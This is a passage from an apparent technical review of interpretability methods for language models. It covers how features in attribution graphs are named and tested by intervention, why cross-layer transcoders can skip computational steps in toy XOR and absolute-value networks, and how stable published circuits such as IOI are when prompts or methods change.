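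The language model had an advantage because it wrote 20 descriptions of each group and the developers kept the highest-scoring one. Only one expert took part. The results still suggest that people describe what a group responds to more accurately than what it does, at least for this question. For the group labeled "state", the expert scored 0.933 on inputs and only 0.477 on outputs. This weakness is worrying because a causal explanation depends on how each group affects the answer.

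### Whether a name predicts an intervention

A name that describes a feature's role should also help researchers predict what happens when they change that feature in the model. Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested names this way on Gemma-2 (2B) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

The researchers first named features by how the features responded to several related sentences. On the Dallas prompt, one late-layer feature was active on the word "is". It might have represented that word or been preparing a particular answer. A language model wrote five short probe sentences about the concepts in the prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". In these sentences, the feature was most active on small words like "is", "as" and "the", and peaked just before the word "capital", so the method named it "Say (capital)".

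Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles. A feature may respond to one word, respond to several related words, stay active across much of a sentence, or prepare the model to say something. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Researchers can trace every name to the rule that produced it, which they can't do with a name somebody thought of while reading. The four roles are still a simplification. When Birardi and Paulo looked for natural clusters in the measurements, three methods suggested between 8 and 13 kinds of feature.

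For the Dallas graph, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. This version had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated version on Neuronpedia put 21 features into five supernodes, and had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Features outside a supernode count as unexplained in both scores here.

Most of the automatic version's advantage probably comes from having about 22 times as many features. Neither score depends on the names, so swapping the labels "Texas" and "capital" would not change either one.

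The intervention test does depend on the names. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about cities in the 49 states other than Texas and tried to make the model answer "Austin". They suppressed the features named after the original city, state or capital, and amplified those named after Dallas, Texas or Austin.

| How the researchers chose the features to amplify | States where the answer changed to Austin (of 49) |
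|---|---|
| Automatic names | 40 |
| Human names | 38 |
| The 100 most influential features, ignoring names | 6 |
| Human names shuffled among the same features | 0 |

The last row is the best evidence that the names mean something. The researchers started from the same hand-picked features and only shuffled the names, and the effect disappeared. The test also amplified far fewer features at a time with human names, an average of 4 compared with about 97 for automatic ones.

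These success rates are somewhat generous because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features at various strengths, and counted a state as a success if any combination worked. If each combination is counted separately, the success rate is 30% for the automatic names and 26% for the human ones. The comparison also covers only one human-annotated graph, because no others existed for this kind of question.

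The automatic names worked less well on some other subjects. The best combination changed the answer as intended for 73% of pairs of states and 78% of pairs of fictional characters, but for only 42% of products and 19% of paintings. Random features never did better than 8%. Some failures suggest that a name had the right topic but the wrong role. To change the answer from the founder of Microsoft to the founder of Oculus, the researchers amplified features named for Oculus, but the model produced "Rift", an Oculus product. They suspect that the features actually represented the product. Similarly, amplifying features for Kansas made the model mention Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital.

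Patel and colleagues also found support for names on simple factual questions. In 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made that answer more likely. Because a name counted as correct if it matched the intermediate step the researchers expected, the test is good at confirming a familiar mechanism but wouldn't reveal an unfamiliar one.

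A more practical test in *ADAG* was less reassuring. The paper used a prompt in which a rushed user asks about five leftover pills, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking all of them. It grouped and named the relevant neurons, then switched each group off or doubled its activity. Another language model judged whether the replies gave harmful advice, and 28% did when no group was changed.

| Name of the group | Harmful replies when off | Harmful replies when doubled |
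|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the first group made harmful advice much more common, as its name suggests. A reader would expect the same from switching off "medication safety deflection", but that eliminated harmful replies. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the number of harmful replies, though the name suggests they should have become rarer. The mismatch may be because the names were based on the neurons' effects at the very start of the reply, while the judge assessed whole replies. Each figure is also based on only 50 replies. Still, a safety researcher who chose which groups to switch off by name could have made the model more dangerous.

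The paper also calls the third group "medical pronouns" at one point and suggests it may be responsible for following instructions in general. A diagram would look equally authoritative with any of these three labels.

### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers can also check names against other people's published explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system around Claude Opus 4.1 that designed and ran its own experiments on the parts of a circuit, which were attention heads and MLP layers, not transcoder features. The circuits came from six published analyses, and GPT-5 matched each of the system's explanations to one of the published ones. By this measure, the system seemed competitive with human experts.

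But the published explanations weren't always a sound standard. One analysis described an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the word just before the current one. The system's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The name may still be a reasonable summary of the head's behavior on some sentences in the original study. But this kind of scoring would penalize a system that rejected the name for good reasons.

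Agreement with a published answer can also come from memory. One of the six tasks uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed individual heads, with their positions in the network and their published roles. On another task, it guessed a mechanism close to the published one. A simpler version of the system, which couldn't design experiments, scored about as well as the full one.

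When Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the first task with scrambled data, accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mix was scrambled, so the system did use the evidence rather than relying on memory alone. Its performance with less scrambling could reflect memory, robustness or both. People who annotate the Dallas graph today may have a similar problem, because they have probably seen Anthropic's diagram and know which boxes to expect.

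As an alternative, the researchers tested whether attention heads with the same supposed function were interchangeable. They swapped parts of two heads' weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

distance = ½ (√JSD₁ + √JSD₂)

JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The first term comes from swapping the weights that determine where a head attends, and the second from swapping the weights that determine what it passes on. A silhouette score then compares distances within groups to distances between groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the five circuits tested, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts had evidently found some real similarities, but their groups were far from sharply distinct. This method also can't check whether a name is correct, since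 two heads could be interchangeable and share the same wrong name.

### Would two researchers choose the same names?

None of these studies had two people independently annotate the same attribution graph and then measured how well they agreed. ADAG used one expert, and Birardi and Paulo used one person's version of one graph. Patel and colleagues had 15 human-annotated graphs but treated each graph's annotation as a single standard.

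The closest measurement comes from Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*. They asked two people to rate AI-written explanations of 17 components in small models whose workings were already known. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for explanations of single components and 0.96 for descriptions of the whole task. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

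κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These raters were given the right answer and only had to decide whether an explanation matched it. Someone annotating a graph has no answer to check against, and must also decide which features to include and how to group them. So the figures from Khan and colleagues show that people can grade explanations consistently, but they don't show that people would write the same explanations.

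This would be easy to test on attribution graphs. Two researchers could group the same 20 features, which form 190 pairs, and an experimenter could count how often they agreed that a pair belonged together or apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they agreed on 150 pairs, or 79%. Most pairs will be in different groups whoever does the sorting, so the researchers would often agree by chance. If chance alone would produce 70% agreement, kappa would be only about 0.3. Two people can also use different words for the same role, so the researchers could try to predict the results of interventions from each other's labels.

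People naming the same features would probably agree more on some than on others. The annotators of BERT's example sentences, for instance, disagreed more often about random sets of sentences than about the sets that most activated a neuron. Everyone may give a simple word detector much the same name, but the abstract features in the middle of a graph leave much more room for disagreement, and those features often supply the reasoning steps in a causal story.

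## Tests on models whose true mechanism is known

A graph can have accurate labels on all its nodes and still show the wrong steps. Such an error is hard to prove for a real language model, because nobody has an independent record of the steps the model took, and perturbation results can have more than one explanation.

Researchers can test graphs against a known mechanism by building a small network by hand. They choose every weight, so they know what each neuron computes and which later neurons use the result. They then train transcoders on the network, as they would on a language model, and check whether the resulting graph has the right steps. This test can show that the method sometimes fails, but not how often it fails on language models.

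### A network that takes two steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and three colleagues used a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the network outputs true only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

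e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. So e is 1 when a is true and b is false, f is 1 in the opposite case, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input a = +1, b = −1, c = −1, d = +1, the first pair gives e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and f = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0. The second pair gives g = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The last neuron gives i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, which means true. If d changes to −1, h drops to 0 and i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

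Neuron i doesn't read a, b, c or d, so the network can't reach the answer without the four intermediate values.

### A graph that shows one

The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder (PLT) and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Both reproduced every output perfectly. The PLT's second layer read only e, f, g and h, and was active only for the four inputs whose answer is true, like neuron i. But when the penalty on feature activity was strong enough, the CLT used no second-layer features.

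Eight first-layer features performed all of the CLT's computation. Four each detected one of the true combinations and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected when the two inputs in a pair were the same and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero.

A simplified feature shows why one step can be enough:

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

For the example traced above, the four inputs contribute 4 in total, so the feature's value is 1. Changing any of them lowers the total by at least 2, so the feature is off for the other 15 combinations of these four inputs. Three more such features cover the remaining true combinations, and together the four features give the right answer without using e, f, g or h.

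A graph drawn from this CLT would have arrows from the inputs to the lookup features and from those features directly to the answer. Anyone who read the arrows correctly would wrongly conclude that the network had memorized which combinations count as true. The usual quality scores wouldn't reveal the mistake. Because the CLT's reconstruction is perfect, the error nodes would be zero, and completeness and the replacement score would both be 1.

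Intervening on the network itself reveals the mistake. If someone sets e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer uses them, i becomes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 for every input, and the network never outputs "true". A reader of the CLT's graph would have no reason to expect this.

Researchers can use the same intervention to distinguish a skipped step from a harmless simplification. Sometimes several layers strengthen one feature without using each other's results, and merging them shortens the graph without losing anything. The seven-step path of Copenhagen features described earlier may be an example. If the behavior survives when researchers cut the connection between the layers, the layers can be merged safely. If it breaks, a later layer depended on the earlier one's result, and the graph should show two steps.

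CLTs don't always skip steps. The graph for the Dallas prompt, which came from a CLT, has "Texas" between "Dallas" and "say Austin". Since this error removes steps, it gives more reason to doubt a direct path in a CLT graph than an intermediate step.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

Training rewards a CLT for reproducing each layer's output with little feature activity. It doesn't reward the CLT for getting there by the same route. In the common version of the method, the penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of all its decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to:

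joint length = √(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖wₙ‖²)

If all n vectors have length 1, their joint length is √n, while their separate lengths add up to n. For a feature that writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1, the joint penalty is therefore 3 and the separate penalty is 9. Writing to a tenth layer in the same way would add only about 0.16 to the joint penalty, but 1 to the separate penalty.

In the XOR network, the shortcut of using one feature that writes to both layers incurs a penalty of about 1.41, while using two equally active features that each write to one layer incurs a total penalty of 2. Both options describe the outputs equally well.

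Some CLTs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their size, so extra decoder vectors carry no penalty. They may even help a feature stay active. *Cross-Layer TopK* ranks each feature on a token by its activity multiplied by the joint length of its decoder vectors and keeps the highest-ranked ones, so writing to more layers raises a feature's rank.

There is also pressure against doing a deep computation in one step, because it usually takes more units. The CLT needed eight features to replace five neurons. The increase was small for this simple task, but it could be much larger for a complicated one.

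### A transcoder that memorized its data

A transcoder for a single layer can't skip over later layers, but it can still learn a different mechanism from the one it imitates. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) demonstrated this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If an input is −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs between −1 and 1, with some set to zero, and it learned almost exactly these two features for each input.

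Olah then repeated one particular input, p, in about 5% of the training data. It had a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a new feature of the form

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are numbers learned in training. This feature recognizes the whole pattern and then outputs the whole pattern. The ordinary features for the first three positions also shifted so that they no longer responded to it. The original layer treats every position separately and has no special response to p, so the transcoder had memorized something that the layer hadn't.

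It did so because activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating three. Olah found that both the repetition and the penalty on activity were necessary, and that their product determined whether such a feature formed.

In an invented example, λ is 1 and b is 2. For the repeated input, the feature's activity is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, and it correctly outputs 1 in each of the three positions. If the second input is lowered to 0.5, the original layer outputs 1, 0.5 and 1, but the memorized feature on its own outputs 0.5 in all three positions. A graph built on this feature would falsely suggest that the first output depends on the second input.

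The difference shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the repeated input, each output of the original layer responds only to changes in its own input, whereas with the memorized feature all three outputs respond to changes in any of the three inputs.

Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes that a transcoder can differ only so much from the model's mechanism, because it has to match the model's true activity after every layer. This is like requiring a sorting program to match another program's memory after every step. The requirement constrains a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) less, because a CLT can predict a later layer's output from features it read several layers earlier.

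### Language models with known neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built something closer to a real model than the XOR and absolute-value networks, which don't process language. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on any token. Each MLP layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors. The researchers know the model's parts, but they don't know in advance how it combines them because nobody designed its algorithm.

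They trained a transcoder on the middle layer, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly. It reproduced the layer's output with a normalized error of only 1%. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and its closest feature was 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a success for transcoders, and it is one compared with sparse autoencoders. But it also shows that a low error proves little. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, although the average could come from a mix of near-perfect matches and complete misses. The study didn't test CLTs.

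Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran a similar check in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that one layer can closely imitate another of the same design without having all the same neurons. They trained a new MLP layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, using the same architecture and number of neurons. The new layer left only 2.3% of the variation in the original's output unexplained, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it.

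### Early layers do more in CLTs

Lange and colleagues then looked for signs of the shortcut in language models, where they couldn't check the answer directly. In a CLT, features in earlier layers can write to more layers, so early features should contribute disproportionately.

The team trained a CLT and a PLT on GPT-2 small with otherwise matching settings and about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The PLT had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance probably came from the cross-layer design and not from GPT-2.

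The bias toward early layers seems real, but it can be much weaker in a larger model than in GPT-2. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers, that could divide 360 active features per token freely among the layers. The third layer received 13.8 features on average, more than the ease of reproducing it would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Both figures fit the theory, but the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the part of the model that is hardest to reproduce.

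For Gemma-2 (2B), Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs made with an existing CLT and an existing PLT. They measured how much of the attribution came from the early layers:

share up to layer n = sum of positive edges from layers 0 to n / sum of positive edges from all layers

This share rose steadily from layer to layer with the PLT, whereas almost all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT. The prompts were a mix of memorized texts, sentences the researchers wrote and sentences from the internet. The team gives the number of prompts as 60 in the description of the method but 45 in the caption of the plot.

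Early attribution doesn't by itself show that the CLT skipped anything, because merging repeated copies of a feature, as CLTs are meant to do, would also shift some attribution toward early layers. The two transcoders also came from different projects, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated, for two public CLTs, what fraction of each feature's squared decoder length went to later layers instead of its own. Features with a higher fraction resembled real neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original model, but call the result preliminary. A legitimate feature that several layers build together might also fail to resemble any single neuron, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the connections are unfaithful.

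### Two accounts of the MIT license

Lange and colleagues also compared the two kinds of graph on the MIT software license, which Gemma-2 (2B) has memorized. The license contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text up to "and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

The PLT graph has two important groups of features near the output. One promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, including "edit", "build" and "sell". Only "sell" gets strong support from both. The verb group gets input from the earlier verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. The "sell" group gets input from features that recognize the "and/or" construction and the license, and directly from words specific to this license. These direct connections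 may reflect memorization. On this account, the model uses general grammatical patterns and adds a small memorized correction.

The CLT graph also has a feature for saying "sell" and one that is active at exactly the commas in this list. But both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify single words or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb group. According to this graph, the model looks up the next word without using grammar.

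If the model uses grammar even on memorized text, it should still predict a sensible verb in the same form after someone changes a few words of the license. If it only looks up the next word, its prediction may fail once the text no longer matches what it memorized.

To test whether the verb features were real, the team had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. When the researchers multiplied the features' activity by −0.7 on the MIT license, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change on an invented license shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

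This is good evidence that the features respond to something general and not just to the MIT license. The steering result is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because these features sit close to the output and directly promote present-tense verbs, so reversing them was bound to make such verbs less likely. The multiplier was smaller than those in the Dallas experiment, but the features' normal contribution to "sell", on which the two graphs differ, is still unknown.

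### Did the PLT invent the grammar?

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT's account of the license might be correct. The model may have memorized the license, and the intermediate steps in the PLT's account may not exist in the model. In the abstract of the version listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, they still call the evidence from language models "preliminary".

The absolute-value experiment suggests one reason to doubt the CLT. The MIT license appears so often online that a transcoder trained on web text may have memorized it, regardless of what the model does. A PLT could memorize it too, but the PLT's verb features were also active on other texts.

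There are also reasons to doubt the PLT. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of PLTs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. About 9,800 of roughly 32,000 features had a close match in the other PLT, but only about 22,000 did when the PLTs had a million features. Most features in the larger PLTs therefore depended on the starting weights. In most setups, more than half of the stable features matched a single neuron in the original model.

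The researchers also compared the Jacobians of a PLT and the layer it imitated. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that matched neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored about 0.05. So most of the PLT's features captured little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

Features that match neurons can have large effects. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of such features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Lange and colleagues didn't check whether the verb features in the MIT license graph matched neurons, but this would be a sensible next step. A match would make it much less likely that the features were artifacts of the PLT. Finding no match would be less conclusive, because several neurons can jointly represent something real. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's examples, a clean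 feature for the word "red" combined a few neurons that each responded to several things.

Graphs of the same model made from ordinary neurons could provide a third point of comparison, since the neurons are certainly part of the model. They wouldn't always settle the matter, though. In the Burlington example, where only the transcoder graph had a box for Vermont, the step may have been an artifact of the transcoder, or the neurons representing it may have been too hard to interpret.

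### Objections to the XOR example

One reader of the XOR work argued that an unfaithful graph matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the network on numbers other than +1 and −1. The simplified lookup features from earlier disagree with the original network on one such input, where a = 2 and b, c and d are all −1. In the original network, e = ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and the answer is true. One lookup feature gives ReLU(2 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 3) = 0, and the other three also give 0, so the lookup version answers false. The trained CLT might behave differently, but a perfect match on all 16 original inputs doesn't guarantee a match on others.

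Lange agreed that the test was interesting but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other.

The disagreement is smaller if predictions include the results of interventions. Stopping the repeated-addition program halfway would leave a partial sum, while stopping the other program would leave a different kind of unfinished result. Likewise, erasing the XOR network's intermediate values changes its answers even on the original 16 inputs. Readers need the true steps if they want to know which step to change, or whether a model reached its answer by reasoning or by lookup, but they may not need them if they only want to forecast outputs.

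Another reader said that a single layer could compute this function and asked whether it mattered that the CLT had found a way to do that. Lange answered that the CLT is supposed to show how this particular network solves the task, which it does in two steps, and that perfect reconstruction isn't the goal. The same reader thought the MIT license case might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, so this wouldn't be a one-off error, and that the team was working on more cases.

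The small size of the example is a more serious limitation, as the researchers say. With only 16 inputs, a lookup table needs few features. To check k pairs instead of two, the two-step method would need 2k + 1 neurons, but a table with one feature for every true combination would need 2ᵏ features. Two pairs would take five neurons or four features, while ten pairs would take 21 neurons or 1,024 features. A CLT might find a shortcut with fewer features than a full table, but skipping steps should generally require more features as the problem grows. Language models can still have many short computations that a CLT can replace with few features, particularly on text that appears often.

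Lange also mentioned that CLTs failed on memorized sequences, which the team couldn't explain. These should have been the easiest cases if CLTs are good at building lookup tables. The failure makes the license comparison harder to interpret, because the CLT may have been working poorly on the kind of text the researchers chose.

### Attempts to fix the problem

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to penalize each decoder vector separately, which would remove the discount for writing to many layers, but they hadn't tried it. A researcher who did, while training CLTs for Qwen 3, reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers. Decoder lengths also varied more, which made the penalty harder to adjust. The trial was informal and didn't test faithfulness directly, but it suggests that the discount may not be the main cause of the imbalance.

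Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. A CLT for an 80-layer model needs decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers, and a limit of five layers per feature would reduce this to about 400. Training would take less compute and long jumps would be impossible, but a feature could still skip a step within its five layers. A penalty on uneven activity would address the symptom more directly, but it might force the CLT to create features for layers that do very little.

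Olah tested a different remedy on the absolute-value network. Training also penalized the difference between the two Jacobians:

penalty = ‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the Jacobian penalty in full would take too much computation for a large model, but researchers can estimate it by checking how the transcoder and the original model respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy network, the penalty eliminated the memorized feature, although the ordinary features for the three repeated positions remained slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder could learn to lower the penalty without becoming more faithful, by using features that are barely active but very sensitive to change. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because when a model spreads one feature over several neurons, its Jacobian also reflects the unrelated things those neurons represent.

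Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each PLT feature with a neuron's input direction instead of random numbers, to keep the features close to the model's real parts. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose input direction at least moderately resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%, without making the reconstruction worse. Much of that resemblance was present at the start of training, so it doesn't prove that the features play the same role as the neurons. They haven't tried the method on CLTs, and it wouldn't by itself stop a feature's output from bypassing a step that the model takes.

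## Statistical tests of published circuits and graphs

The same researchers might have published a different circuit or attribution graph if they had used other example sentences or another pruning threshold, much as a CLT and a PLT gave different accounts of the MIT license. Readers can't tell from the figure how different it could have been. Several groups have measured this variation since 2024, but most studied circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers in small models, so their numbers apply only indirectly to attribution graphs.

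### The circuit for Mary and John

The best-known circuit of this kind explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Kevin Wang and four colleagues published the circuit in 2023. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven groups by role. In their diagram, the groups are labeled boxes connected by arrows. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name. A few heads make the right answer less likely, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the main name movers.

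To test a circuit on its own, researchers replace the activity on every edge outside it, either with zero or with the value it takes on an altered prompt, and compare the output with the full model's. Wang's team reported a faithfulness score of 0.2 for the IOI circuit, but it is hard to tell whether that is good without something to compare it with.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides comparisons for six circuits from earlier research. Researchers had hard-coded two of them into small transformers, so they knew the right answer. The other four came from studies of trained models.

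Shi and colleagues tested each circuit for equivalence, independence and minimality. For equivalence, they compared the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. A perfect circuit should score higher than the model on about half the prompts, and they allowed a margin of ten percentage points. For independence, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining parts' scores still varied with the full model's. If the circuit performs the whole task, those scores shouldn't vary with the model's. For minimality, they checked for unnecessary edges. They added random paths to the circuit, assuming these do nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of them. Removing one of the circuit's own edges should have a larger effect than nearly all of these removals.

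| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Repeat what followed a word earlier in the text | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in the description of a Python function | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Choose "Mary" over "John" | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

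The hard-coded circuits behaved as they should, which suggests that the tests work. However, passing a test means only that the researchers found no significant evidence of a fault, and they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss one.

A circuit can fail all three tests and still do far better than chance. The IOI and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behavior significantly better than random circuits nine-tenths the size of the whole model. Wang's team therefore did find something, despite the results in the table.

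Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about 50% in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how closely either circuit matched the model. A reader who assumed every edge was necessary would be wrong about many of them. But these edges connect individual heads and layers, and the IOI circuit has hundreds of them, while the arrows in its published diagram join whole groups of heads. Removing a fifth of the edges could therefore leave every arrow in place.

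When the researchers replaced the missing activity with activity from altered prompts, knocking out the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. How much a circuit seems to matter in these experiments therefore depends partly on what replaces its activity.

### Drawing the prompts again

Testing every edge by experiment takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate its importance instead. A popular method is EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For each pair of original and altered prompts, it computes

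edge score = (change in the edge's activity) × (average gradient)

where the gradient is how quickly the model's answer responds to a small change in that activity, averaged over several steps between the two prompts. Researchers average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the edges with the largest ones.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a study they first released in October 2025, examined how much these circuits depend on the choice of prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on the IOI and greater-than tasks and a third task that involves matching a verb to a singular or plural noun. In the main experiment, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and found a circuit for each. They measured how similar two circuits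 were with the Jaccard index:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

| What changed | Average overlap | Inputs on which the circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts reworded | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 when researchers redraw the prompts.

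The rows are not quite comparable because the rewording experiment left out the verb task. Circuits for that task disagreed with one of the Llama models on about three-quarters of inputs, so leaving it out probably improved the results in the last row.

Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the method. Even when measured exactly, the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The quick estimates varied more, often by more than their average size.

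Choices about the method also mattered, even with the prompts fixed. For the greater-than task in one Llama model, the researchers tried seven versions of the procedure. One produced a 28-edge circuit that disagreed with the model on 19% of inputs, and another produced a ten-edge circuit that disagreed on 20%. The reported overlap of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only about three edges. A reader shown a figure of either circuit could not tell from its accuracy that the other existed.

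The IOI results from the same experiment are much less informative, despite overlaps as low as 0.071, because the circuits were poor. They had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues also note that their measure counts all edges equally. A few important edges might stay the same while many minor ones change, and a reader of the diagram might then still understand the main parts of the computation correctly.

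Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduces a software library called CircuitKIT. They used EAP-IG on six families of models and found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three samples of prompts. But they compared whole heads and layers instead of the connections between them, and their circuits were large. At the setting they used, a Llama circuit kept 371 of 528 parts, or 70%. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54, so the agreement is better than chance, but by less than the high overlaps suggest.

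### Better estimates and other sentences

A better calculation can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if most of the change in an edge's activity happens in a single step. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the activity changes during that step.

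Suppose an edge's activity rises from 0 to 0.9 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the next, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG treats the rise as two equal halves and gives the edge a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. CEAP gives it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is closer to the edge's actual effect. When Wu and colleagues found circuits from four separate sets of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

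Circuits found with CEAP still differed across kinds of sentence. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences written from several templates. On the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group but almost nothing in common between circuits from different groups. Circuits for the IOI and greater-than tasks also differed between templates.

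This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for reworded prompts. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and didn't reword the verb task, where the split was clear. If Wu and colleagues are right, a circuit averaged over many templates may be a mixture that the model doesn't use on any one sentence. An attribution graph avoids this problem because it describes a single prompt, but readers could be wrong to assume that the model would take the same steps if that prompt were reworded.

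### One graph pruned several ways

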